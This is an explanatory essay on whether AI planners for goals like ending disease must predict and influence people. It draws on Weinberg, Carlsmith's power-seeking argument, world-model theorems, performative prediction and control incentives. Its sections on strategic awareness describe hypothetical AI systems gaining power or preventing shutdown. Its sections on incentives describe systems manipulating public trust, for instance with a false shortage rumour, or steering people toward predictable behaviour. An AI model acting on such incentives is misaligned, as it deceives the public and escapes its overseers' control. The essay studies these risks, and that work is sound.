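# How far AI planning for goals such as ending disease, war or climate change requires predicting and influencing people

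## The question, and what counts as modelling or influencing people

Ending disease, preventing war and halting climate change depend partly on discoveries and partly on what people do with them. An AI system planning for these goals might therefore need to predict human behaviour, and its plans might work only if they changed it. How far either is true is an open question in AI safety. It matters in practice because a system that designs molecules is easier to supervise than one that predicts how people will vote and writes to them. A system can also predict behaviour without influencing it, or the reverse. For example, it can change what millions of people do without modelling any of them.

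Some of the work of vaccination hardly involves human behaviour, while some involves little else. On 11 January 2020 the Chinese authorities shared the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus. Two days later Moderna and a US government research centre had settled the sequence of their vaccine, according to Moderna's *63 days from sequence selection to Phase 1 study dosing*. That work did not require predicting what anyone would do. The later steps were slower. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, and the fact-checking site Gigafact notes that trials across varied groups of people limit how fast such a vaccine can be deployed. Emergency authorisation came about a year after the virus was sequenced, and the review *mRNA vaccines against viral pathogens* gives efficacies of 95% and 94.1% for the two leading vaccines in their large trials.

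Measles is the opposite case. Doctors have had a good vaccine for about sixty years, yet in 2025 only 84% of the world's children received a first dose and 77% a second, according to UN figures reported in allAfrica's *Childhood Vaccination Rate Increases Slightly, but Millions Remain Unprotected* (2026). Preventing outbreaks requires 95%. More than half of the children who received no vaccine of any kind live in fragile or conflict-affected countries. Coverage is also falling in some richer countries that have plenty of vaccine. In the United States, the share of kindergartners with the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine fell from 95.2% in 2019–20 to 92.4% in 2025–26. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New CDC Data Shows Increase in Vaccine Exemptions and Less Vaccine Coverage* (2026) attributes the rise in exemptions over that period entirely to religious and personal reasons.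 A better vaccine would probably do little to reverse the US decline.

### Terms

Six terms recur in every case.

- A *planning system* is an AI system that chooses actions or recommendations by their expected effect on a goal. Example: software that decides which clinics get the next shipment of doses so as to minimise measles cases.
- A *world model* is whatever in a system lets it predict what follows from an action, whether engineers built it in or the system learned it. Example: equations for how fast measles spreads through a school.
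- A *human model* is the part of a world model that predicts what people think, want or do, singly or in aggregate. Example: an estimate that one parent in twelve in some district will refuse the vaccine.
- An *institution* is an organisation, or a settled set of rules, through which people act together. Example: a law that children must have certain vaccinations before they start school.
- *Influence* is any change in what people do that results from the system's outputs. Example: a parent books an appointment after reading a reminder that the software scheduled.
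- *Manipulation* is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Example: the reminder falsely claims that the clinic is about to run out.

Two of these terms differ from ordinary usage. "Human model" is narrower and covers only models of how people behave, so even a detailed simulation of the immune system does not count. "Influence" is wider because it need not be intended. If a system publishes a map of measles cases and parents in the worst-hit districts hurry to the clinic, the system has influenced them even if nobody designed it to.

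### Two scales

Systems differ in how much of human behaviour they represent. The levels below run from least to most.

| Level of human modelling | What the system represents | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Only the physical or formal problem | Choosing a protein sequence from a viral genome |
| Traces in the task description | Requirements written by someone who knew how people behave | "One dose, stable in an ordinary refrigerator" |
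| Averages over populations | Rates and trends | The share of parents in a district who will refuse |
| Particular individuals | What a given person believes or wants | Whether this health minister will approve the purchase |
| People who anticipate and answer the planner | People's expectations about the system itself, and what they do about them | Parents who learn that software picks their reminders, and start ignoring them |

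Some planning that seems to involve no model of people relies on modelling that humans did beforehand and built into the task description, where it is easy to overlook. A system told to find a single-dose vaccine makes no predictions about anyone, but its answer suits forgetful patients and poorly equipped clinics because the person who wrote the requirement knew about both.

At the other end of the table, prediction is a different and harder kind of problem because people, unlike the weather, can react to forecasts. A published forecast of a bank run, for example, can start one. If people react to the planner, it also has to predict what they expect it to do. A world model this rich may also amount to what the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, meaning that it is good enough to predict the effects of gaining or keeping power over people.

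Influence has its own scale, ordered roughly by how much room it leaves people to decide for themselves:

1. Information: publishing case counts by district.
2. Advice: recommending that a ministry open evening clinics.
3. Bargaining: offering families money for each completed course of doses.
4. Persuasion: arguing with hesitant parents, or appealing to them, until they change their minds.
5. Deception: telling them that a shortage is coming when none is.
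6. Coercion: using threats or force, such as keeping unvaccinated children out of school.

These steps are not ranked from good to bad. PBS's *U.S. school vaccination rates inch down again as exemptions reach record high* (2026) attributes the high US vaccination coverage of past years largely to school attendance mandates, which are a mild, public form of coercion. Many people would accept such a mandate from an elected legislature but object strongly to a lie, even one that left every parent formally free to refuse. Manipulation covers more than one step, since it includes all deception as well as persuasion that works by frightening people or wearing them down when it could have given them reasons.

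A plan can influence people a lot while modelling them very little, or the reverse. The map of measles cases might influence a million parents without using any model of how people behave. A very good forecast of which parents will refuse vaccination has no influence on anyone if it is never used.

### Weinberg's technological fix

The hope of solving human problems without changing people is older than AI. Johnston (2018), in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*, traces it to the engineers and publicists of the technocracy movement, which began after the First World War. Their spokesman, Howard Scott, liked to tell a story about streetcar passengers who kept falling from crowded running boards. Laws, policing and public education had not stopped the falls. Engineers then made them impossible by building cars without outside platforms.

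Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, gave the idea its lasting name, the "technological fix". Weinberg (1966), in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, distinguishes social problems from technological projects by how many people have to make decisions. A social problem exists because many individuals behave in a way that harms the group, so the usual solution is to persuade or force many of them to behave differently. He calls this "social engineering", and its tools are legal, moral, educational and organisational. A technological project needs far fewer decisions. In an earlier version of the lecture, *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) says that President Kennedy decided almost alone to send a man to the moon. He adds that success is easy to recognise, since a rocket either reaches orbit or blows up. Weinberg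 therefore asked how many social problems could be turned into technological ones. A technological fix would either remove the problem without changing people's social attitudes, or alter it enough to make it easier to solve.

His examples are a mixed lot, and they need very different amounts of human modelling and influence.

Desalination is the example closest to the streetcar. Social engineers wanted Californians to use less water, or people to stay in the Middle West, where water was plentiful. Weinberg proposed using cheap nuclear power to supply Californians with more water from the sea. Households would not have to change anything, but governments would have to pay. He estimated that a programme large enough to feed ten million additional people a year would cost about $4 billion annually.

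The intrauterine contraceptive device reduces the motivation required but doesn't eliminate it. A woman has to accept it only once, whereas she has to decide to take the pill every day. Weinberg acknowledged that somebody still had to persuade her, and in the earlier lecture he noted the economic case for paying women a flat fee, which is bargaining. He also reported that the Indian government hoped five million devices a year would reduce annual births from 20 million to 13 million. That hope relied on an assumption about how many women would accept and keep the device, which is a model of people at the level of population averages.

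The hydrogen bomb, which Weinberg called the nearest thing to a quick technological fix for war, is the example that fits worst, because it deters entirely through what the other side expects. Weinberg's reasoning was that it leaves leaders "no rational alternative to peace". The leader who holds the bomb has to judge how an adversary will interpret the threat and respond, so the case belongs at the top of the modelling scale, and the kind of influence involved is coercion.

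Weinberg's definition allows this because it concerns attitudes. A fix in his sense means the planner doesn't have to change what people want, but the planner must still know what they want, and may need to know more about it than otherwise. Weinberg wrote that the fix accepts human shortcomings and either circumvents them or capitalises on them, and a planner has to identify a shortcoming before capitalising on it. One of his ideas, which he admitted was fanciful, was to give free air conditioners to Black families in Watts, a district of Los Angeles, on the theory that hot weather brings on riots. Air conditioners are simple technology, but the proposal depends on the theory about rioters, which may well be false.

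He conceded to his critics that technological solutions to social problems tend to be "incomplete and metastable". Metastable is a physicist's term for a state that survives small disturbances but not large ones. These solutions replace one social problem with another, as the bomb replaced the fear of invasion with the fear of annihilation, and somebody has to take social action to put them into effect. Mass production, his fix for poverty, had also taken a hundred years. He agreed that technology would never replace social engineering, but claimed that it gives the social engineer more options and buys time.

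### When a fix works

Weinberg gave no test for telling a promising fix from a fanciful one. Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, and the economist Richard Nelson offered one in the journal *Nature* in 2008, by asking why research had done so much for the prevention of disease and so little for the teaching of reading. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* sets out their three conditions:

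1. The technology largely embodies the cause-and-effect relationship that connects the problem to its solution.
2. People can assess its effects by relatively unambiguous or uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

Vaccines meet all three. A vaccine works because of what is in the vial, so it works even when given by a tired nurse in a badly run health system. Teaching a child to read, by contrast, depends on the teacher, the child and the school, and no method has stayed dominant in a century of trying. Sarewitz and Nelson held that improvement becomes much harder where knowledge has to pass through training, incentives or organisational structures before it does any good. Their explanation of why good fixes succeed is close to Weinberg's. Pielke quotes them in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix* as saying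 that such a fix solves the problem while letting people keep the differing values and interests that block other solutions.

The conditions are only a guide. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, conclude that they are neither sufficient nor necessary for technological progress. Their counterexample is the electric battery, which Alessandro Volta invented without a supporting body of theory or a standard core to improve. They recommend using the rules to screen out poor candidates. In their version, experts score a technology between 0 and 1 on each rule, and a function *F*(*p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃) combines the scores into a degree of promise. *F* never falls when a score rises, it treats the three rules alike, and it equals 0 if any score is 0. Multiplying the scores is one function that qualifies, and it gives about 0.73 for a technology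 that scores 0.9 on every rule. Letting a single zero decide the result is hard to reconcile with the battery, which was invented despite failing two of the rules.

For goals like ending a disease, a larger gap is that none of the three conditions covers *uptake*, the share of people or organisations that adopt a measure once it exists. Sarewitz and Nelson correctly observed that opposition had not stopped the long-term advance of vaccine technology, but this leaves open how many children receive the vaccines. Pielke points out that success can weaken the second condition, because parents who have never seen a case of polio cannot see what the vaccine does for them and may then decide based on whether they trust public health officials. The American figures for measles seem consistent with this but do not prove it.

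One partial remedy is to ask people early what they want. Brookings' *Can We Design A Good Technical Fix?* argues that those who will live with a fix should have a say well before its developers finish it, because developing it involves choices about values as well as engineering. For a planning system, this would mean including people's stated preferences in the task description, so that the system has less need to infer them.

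### Four questions for each case

Whether ending disease requires modelling people is too broad a question to answer, because the goal includes both developing a vaccine and running a vaccination campaign, and the answer may differ for each. We can ask four narrower questions about each plan.

*Can the system compute the plan without a model of people?* It can design a vaccine's sequence with little or no such model. To plan a vaccination campaign that has to reach reluctant parents, it needs at least population averages, unless the people running the campaign supply that knowledge themselves.

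How much an AI system needs to know about people depends partly on who carries out its plan. A system that hands a design to a laboratory and a ministry can rely heavily on what those institutions know about their staff and their public. If it instead places orders or sends messages itself, it must have that knowledge or act without it.

Plans differ in whose behaviour must change, from a few officials who approve a budget to nearly every family in a country. The number of people was the main difference in Weinberg's comparison of the moon programme with birth control. The kind of change also matters, since it is easier to get someone to make a single decision than to adopt a daily habit.

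Most large plans require someone to inform, pay, persuade or compel other people, but that someone need not be the AI system. After a public debate, a legislature can pass a school vaccination mandate based on a system's forecast, and it can repeal the mandate later. If the same system instead writes to each hesitant parent in the words most likely to persuade that parent, vaccination coverage might rise by just as much, but the system itself would be influencing people.

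## The general argument that large goals require a model of people

Each plan needs its own answers to those four questions, but there are two general arguments that the answers will mostly be the same across plans, because any system capable enough to help end a disease or prevent a war would have to predict people. One is an informal argument about which kinds of AI system will be most useful and easiest to build. The other uses mathematical theorems about what an agent must have learned if it succeeds at a wide range of goals.

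### Strategic awareness

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) makes the informal argument in a discussion of whether AI systems might one day seek power over humans. Carlsmith worries about systems with three properties. They have advanced capabilities, meaning they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, political strategy or persuasion. They plan, using a model of the world to choose actions that serve an objective. They also have strategic awareness, meaning they can plan with a reasonably accurate idea of what would happen if they gained or kept power.

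This is a stronger property than having a model of people. Carlsmith's rough test is whether the system could answer certain questions about as well as a person could, such as what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo plays Go at a very high level but fails the test because its model covers only the board. Carlsmith thought self-driving cars failed too, though they make short-term predictions about other people on the road.

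He gives three reasons to expect strategically aware planners anyway, and puts most weight on their usefulness. Running a company, winning a war or passing a law requires some understanding of the situation, the other actors and the available ways to reach the objective. People who want to do such things will want AI systems that can help, creating demand for systems with the necessary world models.

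Another reason is that many valuable tasks come with little training data, so the cheapest way to automate them may be to train one general planner with a broad picture of how the world works and then adapt it to each task. Some current methods also make it hard to keep that picture narrow. Engineers who train a system on a large body of internet text have little control over what it learns about its own situation. The same probably holds for narrower collections such as medical literature, which contains a lot about regulators, patents, drug prices and patients who stop taking their pills.

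Carlsmith's last reason is that strategic awareness may be hard to prevent. A system trained only to predict text might develop internal planning because planning helps with prediction. It might also infer something strategically important from data that its designers considered harmless. Several simple systems might also behave together like a planner, even though nobody designed one.

Carlsmith notes that some tasks don't seem to need planning or strategic awareness, at least at the level of performance he had seen by 2021. His examples are translation, classifying proteins and predicting human responses, so a system could have a good model of people and still lack strategic awareness. Several specialised systems might also do together what one strategically aware system would do alone. To replace a chief executive's planning, for example, one system could generate plans, another could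 predict their effect on earnings, and a third could predict whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical. No single system would be pursuing the company's earnings, although Carlsmith adds that the combination would still be a strategically aware planner. People could do some of the steps, which would let them check the rest, but he expects pressure to replace them as the systems get faster.

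Carlsmith's most important caution is against assuming that if humans use a certain ability to do a task, an AI system will need the same ability to do it. His impression is that such claims have a poor record. For example, one might have expected a program that plays StarCraft, a complex strategy game, to rely on high-level planning, but in 2021 nobody was sure whether the best one did. He writes that he would be substantially comforted to learn that strategically aware planners have no special advantage at the tasks people care about.

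The poor record should lower confidence that a planner for disease or climate change *needs* a model of people. It is much weaker evidence that such a planner would *lack* one, since a planner could acquire a model it doesn't need, either because one is easy to train or as an unintended by-product. Within a large goal, the argument from usefulness is strong for tasks such as negotiating a treaty but weak for tasks such as choosing a protein sequence, so designs with no model of people remain possible.

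### What a competent agent must have learned

The theorems replace intuitions about usefulness with a proof, but they require some strong assumptions. The idea behind them dates back at least to 1970, when Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem. It is usually summarised as the claim that anything able to control a system must be a model of that system, but Conant and Ashby proved something weaker. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that a controller can count as a "model" in this sense even if it does the same thing in every state, so a heater that is always on could qualify.

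Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to prove something more informative. They describe the environment as a *controlled Markov process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and *transition probabilities* P, each of which is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They assume that there are finitely many states and at least two actions, that the agent can always see which state it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change.

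A simple goal in this setting is to reach a certain state now, at the next step, or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, in which the agent must achieve each one before the next, or a set of alternatives, any of which will do. The *goal depth* n is the number of simple goals in the longest sequence. One of the paper's examples is a maintenance robot that can either carry out a long series of repairs or find an engineer.

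The *failure rate* δ limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible one. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest chance any agent could have. If the best possible agent would succeed 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.5 must succeed at least 30% of the time.

The theorem states that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can work out the environment's transition probabilities to within a known error. In that sense, the agent's behaviour contains a world model, however the agent was designed or trained.

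The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observing which one it pursues. Suppose a delivery drone hovers above a clinic, and each attempt to land on the roof succeeds with probability 0.7. Its goal is to either flash a green light and then land *at most* k times in the next ten attempts, or flash a red light and then land *more than* k times. After flashing a light, the drone can't affect the count, because every attempt is the same action with the same chance of success, so it can only improve its chances by picking the likelier option at the start.

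The best choice is red at k = 6, because the chance of more than six landings is about 0.65, and green at k = 7, because the chance of at most seven is about 0.62. An observer who raises k from 0 sees the drone switch from red to green at 7 and concludes that landing succeeds about seven times in ten. With a less reliable drone, at δ = 0.5, the switch could come at 6, 7 or 8, so the observer learns only that the probability is roughly 0.6 to 0.8.

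Writing P̂ for the observer's estimate, the general bound is

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each attempt uses two steps of the goal and the opening signal uses one, so N attempts need a depth of 2N + 1. A depth of n = 101 therefore allows 50 attempts. At δ = 0 the bound simplifies to √(P(1 − P)/N), which is the standard error from trying the action N times and counting the successes. The agent's choices therefore reveal about as much about P as those N trials would.

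For n = 101 the bound comes to:

| True probability | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| P = 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.044 |

An agent that can handle long goals must have learned something about common events, even if it falls far short of the best possible agent. But for a rare event with a P of 0.01, the bound is larger than the probability itself, even for a perfect agent, so an agent could meet every condition of the theorem while treating the event as impossible. Guaranteeing an error of no more than a tenth of that probability would take a goal depth of about 19,800. This is a serious gap for applying the theorem to preventing wars or pandemics, because many of the events that matter there are rare.

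The theorem assumes more than its proof needs: the agent must be competent at every goal of a given depth, but the proof uses only about n of them. Richens and colleagues also tested a version of their method on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem predicts for agents that meet the assumption.

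The theorem doesn't apply to agents that seek only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is perfect at goals due at the next step but has no competence at longer ones, nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its choices. Such an agent has to pick the action most likely to work, which doesn't require knowing how likely any action is to work. For example, a system that chooses between a text message and a letter, with the sole aim of getting a parent to book an appointment today, only needs to know which is more likely to succeed. It could still affect what a great many parents do, so a system can have wide influence on people even when its short horizon limits how much it must know about them.

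### Hidden states and random choices

A planner that works among people can't see every relevant state, because people's beliefs and intentions are hidden. Richens and colleagues left open what an agent would have to learn in that case, and several papers have since addressed that question.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that see only imperfect signals of the state and to agents that choose partly at random. For agents that randomise, the theorem requires δ below 0.5, because otherwise they could make every either-or choice by tossing a fair coin, and their choices would reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker for these agents. At P = 0.5, δ = 0 and 50 attempts, the error bound is about 0.11, compared with 0.07 for agents that don't randomise.

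Cifuentes explains that whether an agent must learn about states it can't see depends on how its goals are phrased. His goals refer to the real state of the world, so the agent can achieve one without finding out that it has. If goals refer to what the agent observes, it can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. For plans that involve people, these two kinds of goal can differ greatly. "Parents trust the vaccine" is a goal about a hidden state, while "parents report trust in our survey" is a goal about an observation, and an agent could become very good at the survey goal with a poor model of what parents believe. Cifuentes also warns that the theorem may fail if slow success counts for less than fast success, as it does in an epidemic.

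Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, reach a related result by assuming that the environment can be reset, so that an observer can recreate the agent's past experience and question the agent repeatedly. The agent must then contain a model of how its *observations* will unfold. Their proof tolerates imperfect resets, which helps with a simulator or a laboratory bench, but nobody can rerun a country's last election even approximately.

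In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) requires only that an agent perform well on average across the test goals, rather than at every one. He keeps the same kind of either-or choice, between at most k successes and more than k, and treats it as a bet. He shows that an agent with a low average loss on these bets, even one that chooses partly at random, can only rarely pick the wrong side when the odds are lopsided. If the agent can't see the full state, it has to keep some memory of the past that works like a belief about what is hidden. It can't treat two histories alike if the bets it faces have clearly different odds after each. Nayebi also notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

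### From environments to people

None of these theorems is about people. To conclude that planning for large goals requires a model of people, one must also assume that the environment contains people and that achieving the agent's goals depends on what those people do.

An agent can work in a world full of people without having any goals that depend on predicting them. If a system designs vaccine sequences and its goals concern only how proteins fold and bind, its performance doesn't test its predictions about people. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent can succeed with a completely wrong model of whatever is irrelevant to its task. They expect success to depend on a few bottlenecks, such as the login step in a task on a website. Their theorem therefore applies to one transition at a time. If an agent performs well on goals that isolate a particular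 transition, the theorem guarantees that its model of that transition is accurate, without assuming anything about its performance elsewhere.

Whether a large goal requires a model of people therefore depends on whether any of its bottlenecks are human. A measles campaign clearly has a human bottleneck, because its success depends on parents bringing their children in. An agent that did well at a wide range of multi-step goals involving vaccination coverage would have to predict coverage, but the theorem wouldn't require it to represent why any particular parent refuses. Of the levels of modelling set out earlier, the theorem guarantees a model of population averages if the states are population averages, and a model of individuals only if the goals depend on individuals.

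One might instead read the theorem as a limit on what AI can do. It shows that competence requires knowledge, but doesn't show that anyone can build a competent agent. Richens and colleagues conclude that if nobody can learn a good model of some part of the world, then nobody can guarantee that an agent will do well at long-range goals there. The theorem therefore implies that if human behaviour is hard to predict years ahead, reliable plans that depend on it will be correspondingly hard to make. Lu and colleagues add a reason to doubt that an agent will be equally competent at all goals. They prove that if an imperfect agent's choices depend only on its goal and the current state, its failure rate will exceed any given level below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal.

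The assumption that every state is reachable from every other also fits human affairs badly. The proof relies on the drone being able to return to its position above the clinic and try again, but a government that has lost the public's trust may never regain it, and people killed in a war do not come back. Without this assumption, the proof no longer establishes that a planner needs a human model, although it may still need one. The most damaging mismatch is probably the assumption of fixed transition probabilities.

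### When people react to the plan

A parent's response to a reminder may well depend on what the parent has come to expect from the sender, whereas a roof has no expectations that could affect the drone's chance of landing.

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas objected to the way economists used macroeconomic models to compare policies that no government had yet tried. The models' equations were fitted to past data, so they summarised decisions that people had made while expecting the old policies. A new policy would change those decisions, and the equations with them. His best-known example is the relation between inflation and unemployment. In the data, years of high inflation tended to have low unemployment, which suggested that a government could create jobs by accepting more inflation. But once workers and firms expect higher inflation, they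 build it into wages and prices, and most of the gain in jobs disappears. Lucas accepted that the equations might still forecast well in the short run if policy stayed the same, even if they were useless for planning a change in policy.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) gives the problem a general form for machine learning. It drops the usual assumption that the data don't depend on the model. Deploying a model with parameters θ changes people's behaviour, so later data come from a distribution D(θ). A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that result from deploying it. Retraining repeatedly leads to a stable model if people's reactions are weak enough, specifically if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how far the data can shift for a given change in the model, while γ and β describe the shape of the loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors.

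Suppose health officials publish a forecast of vaccination coverage. If they forecast 80%, worried parents hurry to the clinic and coverage reaches 90%. Each extra point in the forecast reassures parents and lowers actual coverage by half a point. If officials set each year's forecast to the previous year's actual coverage, they would publish 80%, 90%, 85%, 87.5% and so on, settling at about 86.7%, where the forecast is accurate. If each extra point lowered coverage by one and a half points instead, the forecasts would go from 80% to 90%, 75% and 97.5%, with larger errors each time. In this example γ/β equals 1, so the condition is met when each extra point lowers coverage by half a point, but not when it lowers coverage by one and a half.

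The forecast of 86.7% is accurate partly because parents have reacted to it, so it has also influenced them. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model, which needs no retraining after people react to it, from an optimal one, which has the lowest error once those reactions are taken into account. A system trained to be optimal could reduce its errors by pushing people towards behaviour that is easier to predict, even if its designers wanted only a good forecast.

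One can try to make the theorems apply by including people's expectations in the state. For example, the chance that a parent responds to a reminder may be stable among parents who believe a machine is picking the reminders, even if it changes over time for parents overall. This works in theory, but the state then includes beliefs that the planner can't see, some of them about the planner itself, so the planner needs the richest kind of human model in the earlier table.

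Lucas's objection also suggests that the planner needs causal knowledge. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) summarises a theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024) about agents that keep performing well when something changes how their environment works. These agents must have learned an approximate causal model, meaning one that represents what causes what. Richens and colleagues show that performing well under such changes requires strictly more knowledge than achieving many goals in an unchanging environment. A new policy changes the environment in roughly this way. A planner that has to get the policy right the first time would therefore need to know something about why people behave as they do, which it couldn't learn from the frequencies of past behaviour alone.

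How much people react depends on the plan. They don't react to the choice of a protein sequence while it is still in the computer, and they may not notice a small change to a clinic's delivery schedule. Reactions are likely to be largest when the plan is public, lasts for years and affects people who can gain by anticipating it, as with most climate policy and nearly all diplomacy.

### Knowing about people and having a reason to change them

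Whether a planner has a reason to *influence* people, as well as predict them, is a separate question that can be answered without knowing how good the planner's model is. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) traces worries about the incentives of intelligent agents back at least to papers by Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012, and aims to make those worries more precise using diagrams of cause and effect. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the 2025 world-model theorem, and his colleagues developed this approach further in *Agent Incentives* (2021).

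A *causal influence diagram* has one node for the agent's decision, one for its goal, and others for everything relevant in between. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another, or that the agent sees it before deciding. A diagram for a system that plans a measles campaign might have four nodes: public trust today, the plan, the uptake of vaccines later on, and the number of measles cases, which the system is supposed to minimise. The arrows are:

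- from today's trust to the plan, because the system sees a survey before it chooses;
- from today's trust to later uptake, because trusting parents are more likely to accept the vaccine;
- from the plan to later uptake;
- from later uptake to measles cases.

The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) informally defines two ideas from this literature that separate prediction from influence. A variable has *value of information* if the decision-maker would benefit from knowing it before deciding. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if it can affect that variable and doing so is a means to its goal. Control incentives are easy to find in the diagram because they can exist only for variables on a path of arrows from the decision to the goal.

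Knowing today's level of trust is useful, but the plan can't affect it because it is already settled when the system chooses. Later uptake depends on the plan and affects the number of cases, so the system has a reason to change it.

These differ in size in the following invented example. Suppose that trust is equally likely to be high or low. Sending reminders would bring coverage to 96% if trust is high and 80% if it is low, while home visits by nurses would bring it to 88% either way. A system that doesn't know the level of trust can expect 88% whichever plan it picks. If it knew, it could send reminders when trust is high and nurses when it is low, which would raise expected coverage by four points to 92%. Being able to set today's trust to high would raise it by eight points, to 96%, because the system could then always send reminders, but it has no means of setting trust. *Understanding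 Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) allows that an agent may value control over something it can't affect, but reserves the term "control incentive" for things it can affect, because the term is meant to predict what the agent will do.

The result changes if the diagram covers a longer period. Suppose the campaign runs for five years and this year's messages affect how much parents trust health officials next year. Next year's trust then gets its own node, with an arrow from the plan and another to later uptake. That node lies on a path from the plan to the goal, so the system has a control incentive over parents' later trust as well as a reason to measure their trust at the start of the campaign.

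A system can have a control incentive without manipulating anyone. Opening a clinic in the evening and spreading a false rumour of a shortage both work by increasing uptake, so the diagram is the same for both. To tell them apart, one has to look at which actions the system can take and what its objective penalises. Designers can also write objectives that remove the incentive to control a chosen variable, although this may make the plan less effective.

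Drawing the right diagram can be hard. *Agent Incentives* gives an example of two diagrams that imply the same probabilities under every policy the agent could follow, but only one identifies the control incentive correctly. Someone checking the system can therefore make accurate predictions and still be wrong about its incentives. For people, the causal structure is often disputed. If trust in a vaccine and uptake rise together, trust may be causing uptake, or parents may come to trust the vaccine after their children have had it without trouble. If trust has no effect on uptake or on anything else that reduces measles, the agent has no control incentive over it.

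The goal also affects the result, and designers have more control over the goal. If engineers score a vaccine-design system on how well its candidates neutralise the virus in a laboratory test, its score depends on chemistry and not on anyone's behaviour. If they instead score it on how many people catch the disease, its score also depends on how many people get vaccinated, so the system has a reason to influence whether parents vaccinate their children.

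## Disease: finding a cure, reaching everyone and controlling an epidemic

A plan to end a disease contains goals of both kinds. Someone has to find a drug or vaccine, show that it works, make enough of it and get it to the people who need it. Meanwhile an epidemic may be spreading among people who change their habits as the news gets worse. Once there is a drug, how much the remaining jobs require modeling people depends heavily on the disease.

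### Discovery

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is the best-known AI system for this stage. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and that shape strongly affects what the protein does and which drug molecules can attach to it. Finding a protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the protein's amino acid sequence. In a blind international contest in 2020, its typical error in placing a protein's backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom.

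AlphaFold compares a protein's sequence with those of related proteins in other species. If two positions touch once the protein has folded, a mutation at one tends to come with a matching mutation at the other, because otherwise the protein would stop working. Positions that change together are therefore probably close together. A neural network trained on the roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out turns these clues into coordinates for the atoms and gives each part of the prediction a confidence score. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA and to the small molecules that make up most drugs.

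AlphaFold predicts protein structures without having to predict what anyone thinks or does. Its training data reflects human choices, because laboratories tended to study proteins that interested them and were easy to crystallise. AlphaFold is probably more reliable on proteins like those, but this only affects how well it predicts proteins. Deciding which disease to work on and what a useful drug would look like does require knowledge about people. AlphaFold has also influenced many biologists, who plan experiments around the more than 200 million predicted structures that DeepMind has published, but this influence is mild because it comes only from providing information.

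Turning a predicted structure into a medicine takes much more work. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), no drug that AI discovered or designed had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of October 2026. The closest was zasocitinib, which the FDA is due to decide on in early 2027. Whether it counts as an AI drug is disputed, because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics simulations.

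*AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) describes a drug for which AI both chose the target and designed the molecule. It was the first such drug to complete a Phase IIa trial, an early test of whether a drug works in patients. Its developers took 18 months to get from the target to a candidate drug, which would have taken three to four years with traditional methods. In the trial, patients with a lung-scarring disease improved more on higher doses, but only 71 people took part.

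It is less clear that AI improves a drug's chances once trials begin. At companies built around AI, 45% of drugs advance from Phase II, compared with 29% across the industry, according to PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* (2026). The 45% figure is based on limited data, and the companies may have picked easier targets.

### Trials, regulators and factories

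Drug companies spend about $140 billion a year on human trials, and regulators approve only about 12% of candidates, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*. Most investment in AI drug discovery goes to molecule design, where the technology works best today, rather than to the bottleneck of human trials.

Some firms try to predict trial results by simulating patients. One of them, BioinvestGPT, gave Reuters its forecasts for several prominent trials in advance and has so far been right about five of six. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 11% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence. These simulations model patients' bodies, and they could become very accurate without representing any human decisions.

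Running a real trial requires predicting behaviour, because volunteers have to enrol and some of them stop taking the drug. If a share *q* of the drug group stop early and get no benefit, the average difference between the drug and control groups shrinks to (1 − *q*) times what it would have been. The number of volunteers needed is inversely proportional to the square of that difference, so the trial must be 1/(1 − *q*)² times as large. If 20% stop, it needs 56% more people. A system that designs trials therefore needs at least an estimate of average adherence, which trial staff can usually supply from experience.

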